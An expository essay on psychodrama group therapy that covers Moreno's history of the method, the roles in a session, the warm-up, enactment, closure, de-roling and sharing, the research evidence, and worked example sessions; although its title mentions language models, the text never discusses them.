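# How psychodrama sessions contain role work: warm-up, enactment, sharing and closure, and their counterparts in language models

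## The people, stages and terms of a psychodrama session

Psychodrama is a form of group therapy in which people act out situations from their own lives. A trained therapist leads the session. One member brings a problem, such as a quarrel with a father who has since died, and acts it out as if it were happening now, with other members playing the other people involved. The member speaks directly to the person playing the father, whereas a patient in talking therapy would talk about him. Jacob Levy Moreno (1889–1974), a psychiatrist who trained in Vienna and worked mostly in the United States, invented the method. His third wife, Zerka Toeman Moreno (1917–2016), a Dutch-born psychotherapist, developed it with him and taught it for decades after his death.

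The scenes can be painful, and some players spend part of the session acting as somebody else. So a session needs steps for leaving a scene as well as entering it, and psychodramatists (the therapists who practise the method) have worked out a fairly settled order for them.

### How the method took shape

As a medical student in Vienna, Moreno told stories and improvised plays with children in the parks. In 1913–14 he, a doctor and a newspaper publisher also met several times a week with groups of eight to ten sex workers. The plan was to curb venereal disease and organise a union, but the women gradually found they could help each other with their troubles. Orkibi's *Psychodrama* (2025), a survey of the method's theory and research, traces Moreno's idea of group therapy to these meetings.

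In 1922 Moreno founded the Theatre of Spontaneity, where the actors worked without scripts and the audience joined in the improvising. One actress, Barbara, usually played sweet and romantic parts. According to her husband, she was verbally and physically abusive to him at home. Moreno began casting her in parts that let her be aggressive on stage, and after several sessions the outbursts at home became shorter and less frequent. Moreno counted this among the roots of psychodrama. As a founder's anecdote it proves very little, but it illustrates his hope that what a person does in a role would change how she behaves outside it.

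Authors disagree about when psychodrama began. Karp, in *An Introduction to Psychodrama*, says Moreno founded it in Vienna in the early 1900s. Moreno gave the year as 1921, in a foreword reprinted in the third edition of Blatner's *Acting-In* (1996). Blatner (2005), in a textbook chapter, prefers the mid-1930s. Most of the disagreement disappears if the theatre and the therapy are dated separately. In Orkibi's chronology, Moreno first used the word "psychodrama" in 1919, emigrated in 1925, and developed most of the classical techniques between 1936 and the early 1940s. During those years he ran a sanatorium with a specially designed stage at Beacon, north of New York City, and in 1942 he founded a professional society.

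People often confuse psychodrama with drama therapy, a separate profession that uses theatre methods in treatment, mostly with fictional or symbolic roles. The American drama therapy society dates from 1979. Drama therapists usually train in theatre first, whereas psychodramatists usually start as psychotherapists. *Psychodrama and Drama Therapy* (Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann, 1996) describes a group to which the drama therapist Sue Jennings brought *Antigone*. The participants agreed not to interpret anything in the play in relation to their own families, a connection that a psychodrama therapist would want them to make. Orkibi says that drama therapy may end in a performance, but Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann say that it generally doesn't, so this is a poor way to tell the two apart. The two professions also borrow each other's exercises.

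Blatner, who sees value in both, thinks some patients need the protection of playing a character other than themselves. The choice also affects how a role ends, because a person who has played a scene from his own childhood has no separate character to step out of, as he would after playing Antigone.

### Who takes part

The protagonist is the group member whose situation the others help to enact. The director is the therapist who leads the session. An auxiliary ("auxiliary ego" in older texts) is a member who plays another person, or a part of the protagonist, in the scene. Auxiliaries usually play someone like a spouse or an employer, but Blatner's examples include a bridge in a dream and a nameless pressure on someone's back. Everybody else is the audience, and the director can ask any of them to become an auxiliary. Members change roles from one enactment to the next, so the same person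 may be protagonist, auxiliary and audience member over several sessions.

The double is an auxiliary who speaks for the protagonist, putting into words what he or she has not managed to say. Karp once doubled for a man who was telling his wife of twenty years, over dinner, that he did not like liver. Seeing that his fist was clenched, Karp clenched hers too, slammed it on the table and said she wanted a divorce. He looked shocked, turned to the wife and said "So do I!" Karp takes this as evidence that his fist had shown what he really felt and his words had hidden. A sceptic would say that she gave him the idea. Orkibi insists that the protagonist must get the chance to confirm, correct or reject what a double has said. This is a sensible safeguard, though a startled man may not feel free to use it.

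Two other techniques are very common. In role reversal, the protagonist changes places with another figure in the scene and plays that person. In mirroring, the protagonist steps out and watches an auxiliary play him or her. Directors often use mirroring to make the scene less intense.

The stage is wherever the enactment takes place, even a corner of an ordinary room with the group in a semicircle around it. Blatner recommends a space at least 12 to 15 feet across and, if possible, a raised platform, because stepping up shows everyone that the player is entering a different reality. Moreno called this enacted world surplus reality. In it, a player can get an answer from a dead parent or have next month's conversation today. Karp reports that group members stay off the stage during the drama unless they are playing a role, and that sessions without a marked area often fall flat.

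### The order of a session

The warm-up prepares the group and the protagonist to act. In the enactment, also called the action phase, they play the scenes. Closure of the scene brings the story to a point where the protagonist can stop. The auxiliaries then de-role, meaning that each explicitly gives up their part and resumes their own identity. During sharing, members say how the enactment touches their own lives, without analysing the protagonist. The session then closes, and the director has to judge whether people are fit to go home. In *Quit Crying, Go Home*, a conference handout on how not to end a group, Archer (2015) defines closure as enabling members to feel safe enough to leave, with time to put necessary defences back in place.

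Most authors count three phases, but they don't count the same three.

| Author | Phases | Where the ending goes |
|---|---|---|
| Orkibi | warm-up, action, sharing | closure and de-roling come at the end of the action |
| Karp | warm-up, enactment, sharing | sharing doubles as a cool-down |
| Blatner | warm-up, action, closure | sharing belongs to closure |
| Archer | warm-up, action, integration | sharing is one part of integration |
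| Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann | warm-up, action, working through, closure, sharing | a separate processing session follows |

Much of the difference between these lists is in how they group the same activities. Kellermann's extra phase, working through, is when the protagonist tries out other ways of responding, which Blatner includes in the action. Processing is a review of the work after the session. Karp describes it as part of training, where the director, the trainer and the group discuss how the director got from scene to scene and what might have gone differently.

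The timing of de-roling matters more, and Orkibi and Archer disagree about it. In Orkibi's account, auxiliaries de-role before sharing begins, but the director may then invite them to give role feedback, that is, to report how it felt to be the person they played. Orkibi's sample sentence starts "As your mother", so a player who has just stopped being the mother speaks as her again. Archer puts de-roling after any sharing from the role, so the player leaves the part only once. That order seems tidier, at least for someone who found the part hard to bear, but Archer states it in a list of definitions, without argument or evidence.

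### What should last and what should stay behind

Containment means keeping a role's feelings and behaviour within a set time and place, so that people can bear them and leave them behind. Carryover means that a role's feelings, beliefs or behaviour persist after the role should have ended.

Containment was an early problem for psychodrama. Critics feared that Moreno's method would stir up hospital patients when the aim was to quiet them. Blatner, a firm supporter, agrees that it did, but argues that qualified staff could carry an enactment through to its natural conclusion and help the patient deal with what had come out. Moreno trained his own nurses and aides closely for this. Most other hospitals of the 1940s could not easily do the same, and the approach did not spread to them.

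Carryover is harder to judge, because therapy depends on some of it. Barbara's quieter evenings at home were carryover. So are the results of role training, in which a person practices a future situation, often near the end of an enactment. Orkibi describes it as a "rehearsal for life". Moreno held that roles come before the self, which grows out of them, and that playing a wider range of roles improves mental health. If he was right, a role that left no trace would not help the person who played it.

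The wanted effects of a session are those a person can use afterwards, such as a new way of answering back or a different view of a parent. The unwanted effects are distress that continues after the session and another person's identity that a player cannot drop. The protagonist mainly risks distress, since he or she is mostly playing himself or herself, while auxiliaries risk both.

A single role can have both useful and harmful effects on the person who plays it. Karp imagines a protagonist choosing the group's scapegoat to play a dying mother. The two may form a new bond, and the group may stop seeing that member as a scapegoat. Another member, with low self-esteem, plays someone brave and surprises everybody. Karp wants these effects to outlast the scene, but presumably she doesn't want the first player to keep feeling like a dying woman. De-roling therefore has to be selective, and nobody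 can know in advance which effects of a role will be useful and which harmful.

One response is to select participants carefully. Karp cites minimum requirements from Kellermann, including the ability to role-play without losing touch with outer reality and to feel surges of emotion without losing control of impulses. These requirements seem hard to reconcile with her remark that Moreno designed psychodrama to help psychotic patients, and with the German psychodramatist Grete Leutz's claim, which she quotes, that concrete action helps such patients regain reality. Perhaps a hospital with trained staff can take people whom an open evening group cannot.

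### What the sources can show

Manuals and handouts, such as those by Blatner and Archer, describe what practitioners do or are taught to do, and the reasons given for it. They are not evidence that a step works. Blatner warns that people with too little training have run psychodramas and "generated casualties rather than cures", but he says this in passing and gives no figures.

Case reports make up most of the literature. Orkibi attributes this to many psychodramatists working in private clinics, away from research universities. *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* (Orkibi and Feniger-Schaal, 2019) also describes a field with many clinical descriptions and relatively few intervention studies. A case report can show what happened, in what order, and that a given harm or benefit is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also weak evidence about causes,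 because the author is often the therapist who ran the session.

Small studies that measure a group before and after treatment provide numbers but have no comparison group, so people may have improved anyway or because of something else in their lives. Controlled trials deal with that better. Orkibi and colleagues pooled thirty controlled studies of psychodrama and drama therapy, with 1,567 participants, and found a medium effect on mental health of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.64). The two therapies did not differ significantly, but that doesn't show they are equally effective.

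These trials mostly test whole courses of treatment. An older meta-analysis by Kipper and Ritchie came closer to testing the parts. According to *Psychodrama Group Therapy for Social Issues* (2021), a review of controlled trials, it covered work published from 1965 to 1999 and found a larger effect, 0.95, with role reversal and doubling, both part of the enactment, more effective than the other techniques. Crediting any one step is harder still in trauma research. *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma*, a systematic review, includes nine psychodrama studies that followed the classical method to varying degrees, and some combined it with mindfulness, yoga or medication.

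Trial designers also use the word carryover, in a narrower sense. In a crossover trial, each participant receives two treatments in turn, and carryover is the effect of the first that persists into the second. Researchers leave a gap without treatment, called a washout period, to remove it. This design is a bad fit for a therapy that works as Moreno hoped, because its benefits are meant to last.

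Orkibi advises researchers to define the essential components of psychodrama before a trial and to check that therapists deliver them. In the example definition Orkibi offers, the group enacts at least one scene, the director uses at least one of the four core techniques (doubling, mirroring, role reversal, and soliloquy, in which the protagonist thinks aloud), and members play roles for the protagonist. The example also leaves out the steps that end a session, which are closure, de-roling and sharing. Researchers could add them, but a trial could meet the example definition without de-roling anyone, and its result would then not show whether de-roling helps.

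## Warm-up and enactment: a session about asking for a raise

A 2021 psychodrama textbook for social workers has a short example about Roy, who is afraid to ask his employer for a raise. His group chooses him as protagonist, and he plays three scenes: a meeting with his boss, a confrontation with his father, and the meeting with his boss again. The example shows how one scene leads to the next, but the textbook doesn't report whether Roy ever asked for the raise outside the group. It also leaves out the warm-up, the interview and most of the casting, so any account of those steps has to rely on usual practice, which Roy's group may not have followed.

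Murray and Branagan, in *The Psychodrama Process*, describe a very similar session at more length. Their protagonist, Bob, works in a civil service finance department, has a boss who shouts at him, and is in treatment for drinking. They made Bob up from themes common in that kind of treatment, so his case is no stronger as evidence than Roy's. But they give the director's questions line by line, so the reader can see how a director gets from a complaint about a boss to a scene from childhood.

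### Warming up

Many warm-ups get people out of their chairs. In one common exercise, the director turns the room into a scale, with one wall as 0 and the opposite wall as 10, and members stand at the point that matches their answer to a question. In Roy's group, the question might be how easy they find it to ask for something at work. In another, each corner of the room stands for a topic, and people walk to the one that suits them. In a third, the group stands in a circle, somebody makes a statement, and everyone it applies to steps in.

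The textbook suggests three rounds of the circle exercise for patients in addiction treatment. They name something they like that is unrelated to addiction, then a consequence of the addiction, then a hope for recovery. People start with a safe topic, briefly address a painful one and finish by looking ahead, much as they would over a whole session. If the subject could stir up trauma, the director may make all the statements and keep them broad, so that no member leads the group too far into painful material.

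Members of Bob's group acted out dialogues between their "real self" and their "ideal self", and by the end Bob wanted to work on his inability to assert himself.

Moreno took the idea of warming up from his Theatre of Spontaneity, where a stenographer might have to improvise the part of an angry policeman with no notice. The players began with what he called starters, bodily attitudes and mental images that were supposed to bring on the feeling. The aim was spontaneity, by which Moreno meant a readiness to respond adequately to a new situation or find a new response to an old one, not acting on impulse. Roy's meeting with his boss is an old situation, and his old response is to freeze. Without a warm-up, he will probably freeze on stage too, or talk about freezing instead of acting out the meeting.

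*The Transmogrification of Warm-up*, a critical history of the term, quotes two observations by Moreno that help explain why this takes time. He thought that a person who tries to be spontaneous also has an inner observer working against the attempt, as people may notice when they worry about looking silly in a party game. He also found untrained people easier to warm up than professional actors, who had spent years repeating fixed scripts. By that reasoning, Roy may be hard to warm up, since he has presumably had a lot of practice at saying nothing to his boss.

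The same history argues that Moreno used "warm-up" for four things: a process applied to a group, the group's state, a process that prepares one person, and that person's state. The difference between process and state matters in practice because a director can take everyone through the exercises and still have a protagonist who isn't ready. When a member won't join in, psychodramatists usually say he is warmed up to something else, not resisting.

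Directors are strict about the warm-up because they think everything later depends on it. Moreno often suggested that there was no such thing as a bad psychodrama, only a poor warm-up to one. Archer tells trainees that insufficient warm-up leads to insufficient action. Their reasons are plausible. During the warm-up, members become less anxious and begin to trust each other, and the people who will play Roy's boss and father get used to moving and speaking in front of the group.

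Moreno's version of the claim is hard to disprove, though, because any session that goes badly can be blamed on a poor warm-up. A fairer test would measure people's readiness before the enactment and see whether it predicted how the session went. A new scale for state spontaneity, meaning how spontaneous a person is at a given moment, might make this possible. Biancalani and Orkibi published a first validation of it in 2025, and people who scored higher were less anxious at the time. That fits Moreno's theory, but it doesn't show that exercises raise spontaneity or that people get more out of an enactment after a warm-up.

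A group can also be warmed up too much. Moreno wrote of "rudimentary" and "over-heated" warming up, and dos Santos and Conceição (2014), in *Psychodramatic spiral*, compare both to the muscle injuries of athletes who warm up too little or too much. They think depressed patients need more warming up and euphoric patients less, and they warn that a group cools down when the director talks too much. Moreno also noticed that a person may warm up easily to one state, such as anger, and hardly at all to another, such as sympathy, so a director can't expect a general warm-up to prepare everyone for the same scene.

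### Choosing Roy and agreeing on a goal

A protagonist can volunteer, the director can pick someone who seems ready, or members can take turns on a schedule. According to an introduction hosted by the Moreno Museum, the subject can also emerge from a creative group exercise. Roy's group chose him, which is the textbook's preferred method when there is time.

In the usual procedure, volunteers step forward and briefly name a topic and a goal. Everybody else puts a hand on the shoulder of the volunteer whose topic would help them most that day, or stands next to that person if they prefer not to touch. The director tells them to choose based on the topic alone, because some members will otherwise vote for whoever seems to need or deserve a turn. The people around each volunteer then say why they chose that topic.

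The vote gives other people a stake in Roy's problem before he starts. Those who chose his topic have some trouble asking for things themselves, and they will play his boss or watch him face his father. But the method is hard on any volunteer whom nobody picks, since that person has just offered a painful subject in public. Directors try to make up for this by asking who else can relate to the unchosen topic. It's also doubtful that people can separate a topic from a person while touching that person's shoulder in front of the group. If they can't, the claim that the protagonist stands for the whole group is weaker than it sounds.

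Next, the director interviews Roy. The two would typically walk in a circle around the stage while Roy says more about his problem, and group members might raise a hand whenever they hear something they recognise. Moreno wanted this interview kept brief because a protagonist who explains his problem at length stops getting ready to act it out.

By the end of the walk, the director and protagonist should have agreed on a goal, which psychodramatists call the contract. Bob's was to explore his tendency to withdraw when he feels criticised, and to learn to deal with criticism differently. Roy's example gives only his topic, the fear of asking for a raise, but a similar goal might be to find out why he freezes in front of his boss and to practise asking. The director may also remind the protagonist that he is in control and can change the pace or direction.

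### Setting up the office

Roy then sets up his boss's office on the stage. The protagonist usually does this himself, using chairs as the furniture and perhaps a coloured scarf for something that matters in the scene. The director tells him to show the place rather than describe it. Here the session moves from the group room into surplus reality, and Roy speaks in the present tense from then on. After the enactment, the group takes the set apart.

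According to the textbook, moving the furniture warms up Roy's body and imagination and helps the group picture the scene. Practitioners also believe that people recall a memory better through movement than through talk alone. This belief most needs evidence, but the textbook only cites another manual for it.

Roy also has to cast the boss. He would normally choose the auxiliary himself, but that person has never met the boss. Role reversal lets Roy show the auxiliary how the boss behaves. Bob, for example, first played his own boss, complaining that a document was full of mistakes and asking whether Bob was incapable of learning. Then he chose a member called Frank to play the boss, returned to his own role, and heard the reprimand from Frank.

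With this method, the boss on the stage is the protagonist's version of the boss. The scene can show how Roy sees the man, how he stands in front of him and what he holds back, but it can't show whether the real boss is a bully or just brusque. Bob's director checked this a little by asking whether others in the office had trouble with the boss. Bob said the boss sometimes shouted at them but they seemed to get on with their work.

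### The boss, the father, and the boss again

In the office scene, Roy plays a recent meeting in which he tried to ask for a raise. He feels frozen and intimidated and can't bring himself to ask. The scene shows the problem and also helps the director assess Roy, since a protagonist who can play his own boss, stop, and say what he is feeling is probably steady enough to go further.

The director then asks a few questions, which the example doesn't give, and Roy says that his boss reminds him of his father, who was demanding and at times violent. Bob's director asked what he was feeling, what he did next (he went back to his desk, and later got blind drunk), and whether there had been earlier times when someone criticised him and he swallowed his feelings, complied and ended up feeling worthless. Bob said it was the story of his life.

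That last question is leading because it presupposes that the trouble with the boss has an older origin and suggests what the older scene should look like. Roy may have made the link to his father unprompted, and it may be true. But a man who has just failed to stand up to one authority figure, in front of a sympathetic group, can very likely think of another. The example leaves out the possibility that Roy is afraid because asking for a raise is frightening.

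In the father scene, Roy confronts his father and expresses fear, sadness and anger. He brings in what the textbook calls strengths-based roles, in which auxiliaries play qualities or supporters he can draw on. The example doesn't list the ones Roy used, but elsewhere in the book a woman called Jodi talks with her own courage, and when she runs out of words in that role, other members double for her until she can go on. Because Roy's father was violent, a director might also represent him with an empty chair, which puts less pressure on the protagonist than a person does. Directors make many more changes when the work centres on trauma.

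The textbook places the catharsis in this scene, for Roy and for the group. Aristotle used the word for the way a tragedy purges pity and fear in its audience, and Moreno moved it from the audience to the players. Psychodramatists speak of a catharsis of abreaction, in which blocked feelings come out, and a catharsis of integration, in which the person takes those feelings back as his own and makes some sense of them. Archer says that the action phase may include a catharsis of emotion and should include an integration of insights. Blatner, more strictly, holds that an integration should follow every abreaction. By that rule, if Roy shouts at his father, he should then also come to see, for example, that he has been answering his father every time he faced his boss.

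There is a little evidence about what participants find helpful. Kellermann (1985, 1987) found that members of psychodrama groups named insight, catharsis and interpersonal learning, and so did members of groups that only talked. Yoon and colleagues (1998) studied psychotic patients in a Korean day programme and found that protagonists valued catharsis highly, while audience members valued the sense that others shared their troubles. These are participants' opinions, and they may be skewed because people tend to remember the most dramatic part of a session. Kellermann's findings also suggest that people can have these experiences without a stage, which is awkward for psychodrama.

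The textbook adds that the scene could end well for Roy and his father, to give Roy a corrective emotional experience, a new experience that counters the old one. Bob's session is an example. After a scene in college, he was almost frozen and rocking himself, and the director asked how old he felt. He felt about six and was in a school corridor, because a teacher had sent him out of a singing lesson for his bad voice and the other children had laughed. The director had somebody else play the child so that Bob could watch from outside. Then the adult Bob shouted at the teacher, hit out with a padded bat, and comforted the boy. Finally, he played a better teacher, who picked the boy to play the tambourine, and the whole group sang.

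Everyone in the room knows that none of this happened. Murray and Branagan justify the enactment with Moreno's view that a true second experience can release us from the first. It may well do so for a while, but we can't tell from a made-up session whether the release would last until Monday morning.

In the last scene, Roy returns to the office to practise asking for a raise, with the group's support and the strengths he found earlier. The textbook says that his transference onto the boss, his habit of reacting to the boss as he would to his father, has now dissipated. That seems a lot for one scene to achieve. It seems more plausible that the practice helps, because it is role training, and a director can stop it, point out what isn't working and have the person start again, as Zerka Moreno described in 1944.

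Bob's return to his boss also shows a weakness of role training. He tells the boss that he can't think straight when someone shouts at him, and that he needs help with the format of his documents. The director then reverses the roles, and Bob has to answer as the boss. He stammers, says he is surprised, and offers to team Bob up with a colleague. So the concession comes from Bob himself. Discovering that he can imagine a reasonable boss may be very valuable to him, but the real one hasn't agreed to anything. Moreno's technique of resistance interpolation, in which the director changes the scene to make new demands on the protagonist, could help here. The example doesn't mention it, but Roy's director could tell the auxiliary to refuse the raise, so that Roy also practises hearing no.

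### The spiral and the curve

Directors learn two diagrams for a session of this kind. Goldman and Morrison's psychodramatic spiral (1984) arranges scenes by how far back they go. The protagonist starts at the outer edge with the present problem, moves inwards through recent and then older events, and comes back out to the present problem with a new way of handling it. In the prototype that dos Santos and Conceição describe, a woman plays scenes from work, her home, her first marriage, the deep past and early childhood, and then does role training. Roy's spiral is much shorter and has only one step inwards. According to the textbook, some psychodramas have only one or two scenes.

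Hollander's curve plots emotional intensity against time as a bell shape, low during the warm-up, highest in the middle of the enactment, and falling towards the sharing. The textbook dates the curve to 1978, but Remer's *Chaos Theory and the Hollander Psychodrama Curve* (1997) gives 1969.

| Roy's scene | When it happens | On the spiral | On the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can't ask his boss | recent past | outer edge | rising |
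| He confronts his father | further past | centre | peak |
| He practises asking | near future | back at the outer edge | falling |

The curve also includes the warm-up before Roy's scenes, at its lower left, and the sharing after them, at its lower right.

The two diagrams agree in Roy's case because his oldest scene happens to be his most intense. But the spiral tracks the age of an event, while the curve tracks the strength of a feeling. Someone else might speak calmly about a hard childhood and break down over last week's phone call from a daughter. A director who followed the spiral with that person would miss the event that hurts.

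### Pacing as containment

Both diagrams include advice about containment, and the agreed goal also helps by limiting what the session is about. At the time of Bob's school scene, his father was dying of cancer and his mother was exhausted, so the boy had nobody to tell. The director could easily have spent the rest of the session on the father's death, but went back to the goal of learning to deal with criticism differently and had Bob stand up to the teacher. The father's illness stayed in the background as the reason the boy had kept quiet.

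But the goal puts a weaker limit on how deep the work goes. Roy offered the group a problem about pay and found himself facing a violent parent. In principle he could have stopped, but it isn't clear he knew when he volunteered that a talk about his salary might lead there. A careful director would probably tell him so during the walk around the stage. The agreed goal limits the director's choices much more than it limits what comes up.

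The director raises the intensity in steps, seeing how Roy copes with each scene before moving to a harder one. One of J. L. and Zerka Moreno's rules for psychodrama is that warming up goes from the periphery to the centre, so Roy plays his boss before he plays anything about his father. When a scene becomes too much, the director can turn to mirroring, as Bob's director did. The textbook also describes a man called John who could not find words to answer his own addiction, which another member was playing. The director stopped the scene and had him play a father defending the family dinner from a seagull. John shouted at the seagull easily, and the director could then go back to the original scene. Something similar might work if Roy froze a second time.

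The director needs to leave time for the downward half of the curve. Roy's return to the office is part of it, because it puts him back among the ordinary problems he came with and gives him something practical to do. Bob's group had two and a half hours in total, but neither example shows how the time was divided, so they give no rule for when the climb has to stop. A director who is running late can do fewer scenes, or have the group make a sculpture, placing people in fixed positions to show a relationship, which is slower and more contained than a full enactment. Perhaps the most useful lesson of the curve is that it's a mistake to start a father scene twenty minutes before the end, however ready Roy seems.

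An obvious objection to the curve is that a trainee may look for its peak and push a protagonist towards tears because the diagram shows them coming next. Orkibi replies that people go through a session at different rates and that directors should not press them towards a cathartic peak. An insight, or the chance to finish something left unfinished, may be enough. This is good advice, but the rest of the training makes it harder to follow. The textbook describes scenes going further into the past until they reach a climax, and according to Archer's rule, insufficient action is due to insufficient warm-up. A director with a quiet protagonist can't use the curve to decide whether the man has had what he needed or wasn't warmed up properly.

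Dos Santos and Conceição give an example of pushing. Their patient, a 49-year-old carpenter with a severe drinking problem, kept dreaming that he stood at the edge of an abyss. On stage, he stood on a chair while other group members played the rocks, which he said were his alcoholism, and told him to stay with them. When the director asked whether he was thinking of dying, he said no, he was thinking of saving himself. The director then had two members push him off the chair. He trembled and said he was very scared, and the director put someone else in his place and let him watch the scene from outside.

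The session went on to the crucifixion and to an embrace with hope, played by another member. The published account ends there, without a scene that returns him to his work or his drinking, so as far as one can tell, he went into the spiral but didn't come all the way out. Dos Santos and Conceição present the case as a success for their own warm-up model, which they lay over Goldman and Morrison's diagram. The model moves from bodily exercises to thoughts, then to imagined pictures, setting the scene, and finally a link between present and past. They report no follow-up and don't compare the session with any other. They also repeat Moreno's warning against doing psychotherapy with a method that science has not proven.

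That paper is typical of the evidence for both diagrams, which are teaching devices. Hollander presented the curve in *A Process For Psychodrama Training*, and Goldman and Morrison meant the spiral as a guide for directors. Remer uses the curve to set out psychodrama theory next to chaos theory, which explains the curve but doesn't test it. The textbook points out that the spiral looks almost identical to the procedure in EMDR, a trauma therapy in which patients recall a memory while moving their eyes from side to side, but this likeness doesn't test the spiral either.

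No study seems to have compared sessions run according to either model with sessions run some other way. A more modest test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask every group member, every ten minutes or so, to rate how strongly they felt, then count how many of the resulting curves were bell-shaped.

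## Closing the scene and leaving the role: the cast of columbinus

Roy's last scene, in which he goes back to the office and practises asking for a raise, is a common way to close an enactment. He has done what he came to do, but the group can't stop yet. One member has played his boss, another may have played his violent father, and a few more have played his strengths. Some of the chairs still represent the office. The director has to end the story, help each player out of his or her part, and make the stage an ordinary part of the room again.

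Stage actors also have to leave their roles, usually without help. In 2013 the director of a student play about a school shooting arranged help for her cast, and a first-year student then tried to find out whether it had worked. The student's project is a reasonable example of how to study de-roling and of how hard it is to tell whether it works.

### Bringing the story to a stop

The simplest way to close a scene is to ask the protagonist what would have to happen for it to end well, and then act it out. The director can also ask the protagonist for one last sentence or a promise about what they will do next. In a 1969 article on warm-up and "sum-up", Weiner and Sacks suggested having the protagonist review the main insights or the most memorable moments.

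There is no standard ending, and Kellermann's *Focus on Psychodrama* (1992) lists 29 kinds of closing action that directors commonly use. Blatner's *Foundations of Psychodrama* describes several techniques for ending a scene. In one, the protagonist reads out an imaginary letter, which either gives the other person advice or acknowledgment or says what he secretly wishes that person would write to him. Roy, for example, could read a letter from his father. In a goodbye scene, the protagonist finishes something that a death or a separation left unfinished. In a guided fantasy, the director helps the protagonist or the whole group relax and talks them through an imaginary journey. Directors also use mirroring at the end of a scene, so that the protagonist can watch the version of the scene in which he spoke up.

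Kipper, in a 1986 book on clinical role-playing, and Kellermann give several purposes for closure. It should steady the protagonist's emotions, bring him back from surplus reality to the actual room, and give him some hope, a plan and a satisfaction that may be real or only symbolic. It should also help him think differently about the problem, let him practise new behaviour, and help the group members apply what they have learned to their own lives.

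These purposes can conflict. If Roy's stage father apologises and embraces him, Roy gets a symbolic satisfaction, but his real father hasn't apologised. Roy has to remember that when he goes back to reality, and his return to the office should help him. The carpenter's session, which ended in an embrace with hope, had no scene like the return to the office.

Goldman and Morrison, who drew the psychodramatic spiral, want the ending to be "on a high note or some other positive possibility". The "other positive possibility" deserves more attention than the high note. If Roy tries a third time and still can't ask for the raise, a director who needs a high note may coax him into a triumph he doesn't feel, and he will discover in his boss's office that it wasn't real. It might be better to end with one sentence that he thinks he could really say. Kellermann's advice to tie the ending to the agreed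 goal also helps, because it gives the director something to go by other than the mood of the room. If the goal was to practise asking, a reconciliation with the father doesn't meet it, however moving it is.

A scene can also end well for the protagonist and badly for somebody else. The man who played Roy's father has just had several minutes of fear, sadness and anger directed at him, and he may have had to look pleased with himself throughout. Ending the story does little for him, so he needs a separate step to leave the role.

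### Giving up the part

In the usual form of de-roling, each player turns to the protagonist and says something like "I am no longer your mother, I am a group member named Scott" while wiping or shaking the role off. A player who wore a scarf to show the role takes it off. This takes a few seconds. In Blatner's similar version, the player stands up, brushes himself or herself down, turns round or makes some other clear gesture.

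The sentence names both the identity it ends and the one it restores. Because the player says it to the protagonist, it probably helps the protagonist as well. Roy has to sit in a circle with Scott afterwards, and it may be useful for him to hear Scott say that he isn't Roy's mother. But a person can say the sentence by rote. Actors have a longer version, which *In the Wings* (Arias, 2019), a review of research on actors' mental health, includes among drama therapy's methods. The actor says his or her own name and then the qualities that make him or her different from the character, which is harder to do without thinking.

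Blatner has a similar technique for protagonists who confuse two people. If a man treats his wife like his mother, two auxiliaries play the women and stand several feet apart. They step towards each other for every similarity he names and away for every difference. Roy's director could use it to check whether Roy's transference onto his boss had really gone, by having him list how the boss and his father differ.

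Wiping and shaking are for the part of the role that is in the body. A man who has played a bully may still have his jaw set and his chest out. The practice has some basis in theory. Moreno's players used bodily attitudes as starters to bring on a feeling, so dropping the attitude might help the feeling go. But the argument is weaker for ending a feeling than for starting one, because clenching a fist may make someone angry within seconds, and the anger may easily last after the fist is unclenched.

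Removing a scarf or a prop lets everybody see that the role is over. Some drama therapists and actors hand the object back to the director, which gives them a witness and makes it harder to leave the role only partway. Striking the set, or taking the scene apart, shows that the scene is over too. It reverses the scene setting that took the group into surplus reality, and practitioners think it cools people down as scene setting warmed them up. It also returns the furniture to ordinary use, since somebody may have to sit on the chair that was Roy's father ten minutes earlier.

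Writers on psychodrama mostly discuss de-roling as something auxiliaries do. Blatner rightly mentions protagonists too, because role reversal puts them into other people's parts. Bob, for example, played his own shouting boss and later a kind teacher. A protagonist who has spent five minutes as his own violent father, using the father's voice and gestures, also has a role to leave, and it may be harder to leave than the auxiliary's because he learned it at home.

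A few seconds may be enough to leave a minor role, but some of Blatner's other entries imply that a deeper one takes longer. In the crib scene, group members lie on the floor as babies while the director pats them and speaks soothingly for at least ten minutes. Blatner treats this as a form of hypnosis. The director first rouses them in role, as babies who begin to wake and stretch a little, and then brings them back to themselves.

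Blatner also retells Zerka Moreno's case of a patient who had the delusion that he was Jesus Christ. Staff members and co-therapists played disciples and similar figures, and the patient acted out rituals with them until he could begin to let go of the need to stay in role all the time. The ordinary sentence, "I am not Jesus," would have been useless to him because he couldn't say it. If the story is accurate, some roles end because the person has played them for long enough. It is one brief anecdote, though, and patients with delusions sometimes improve for other reasons.

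Practitioners also report that the person a protagonist chooses for a part often has unresolved feelings connected to it. A woman asked to play a dying mother may have a dying mother herself. Taking off the scarf and saying her name won't remove a feeling she had before the scene began, so she will need to talk about it during the sharing. The director can't tell whether she is in this position from how well she says the formula.

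### How drama therapists end a session and a course of treatment

Drama therapy sessions also include de-roling. In Drama Therapy Central's *Key Principles*, Sally Bailey, a professor of drama therapy at Kansas State University, describes a typical session. The group checks in, warms up, and does and discusses at least one main activity. Those who took roles then de-role to reconnect with themselves, and the whole group finishes with a game, a ritual, a song or a review of the session.

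The drama therapist Renée Emunah divides a course of treatment into five phases, the last of which closes the group's work. In the first, dramatic play, members get to know and trust each other through games and improvisation. In scenework, they build their acting skills. In role play, they explore their problems through fiction, such as a made-up family quarrel or a fairy tale whose hero faces a crisis like theirs. In the fourth phase, culminating enactments, they act out personal material directly, sometimes through psychodrama. In the final phase, dramatic ritual, the group may perform something it has created, hold a private ritual, or meet to review what members have learned and how they have changed, say goodbye, and thank those who helped them.

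In this model, people move gradually closer to their own lives and then leave through a formal ending. That ending has to do more than de-roling, because members are leaving the group and the people they have become close to, as well as any part they played. A group that has worked together for months may want to show somebody its work, though a public performance seems an odd way to end because it puts people back into role in front of strangers.

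Many groups never get that far. Bailey mentions that American health insurance often pays for only six to eight sessions, and says that children can get the full benefit from play and fiction alone. Some adult groups with severe trauma stay at an earlier phase because they haven't built enough trust, which Bailey doesn't count as failure. But if the five phases are treated as a timetable, a group that stops in phase three would miss its ending. A sensible therapist would hold a goodbye session anyway, and the short closing activity each week gives some protection until then.

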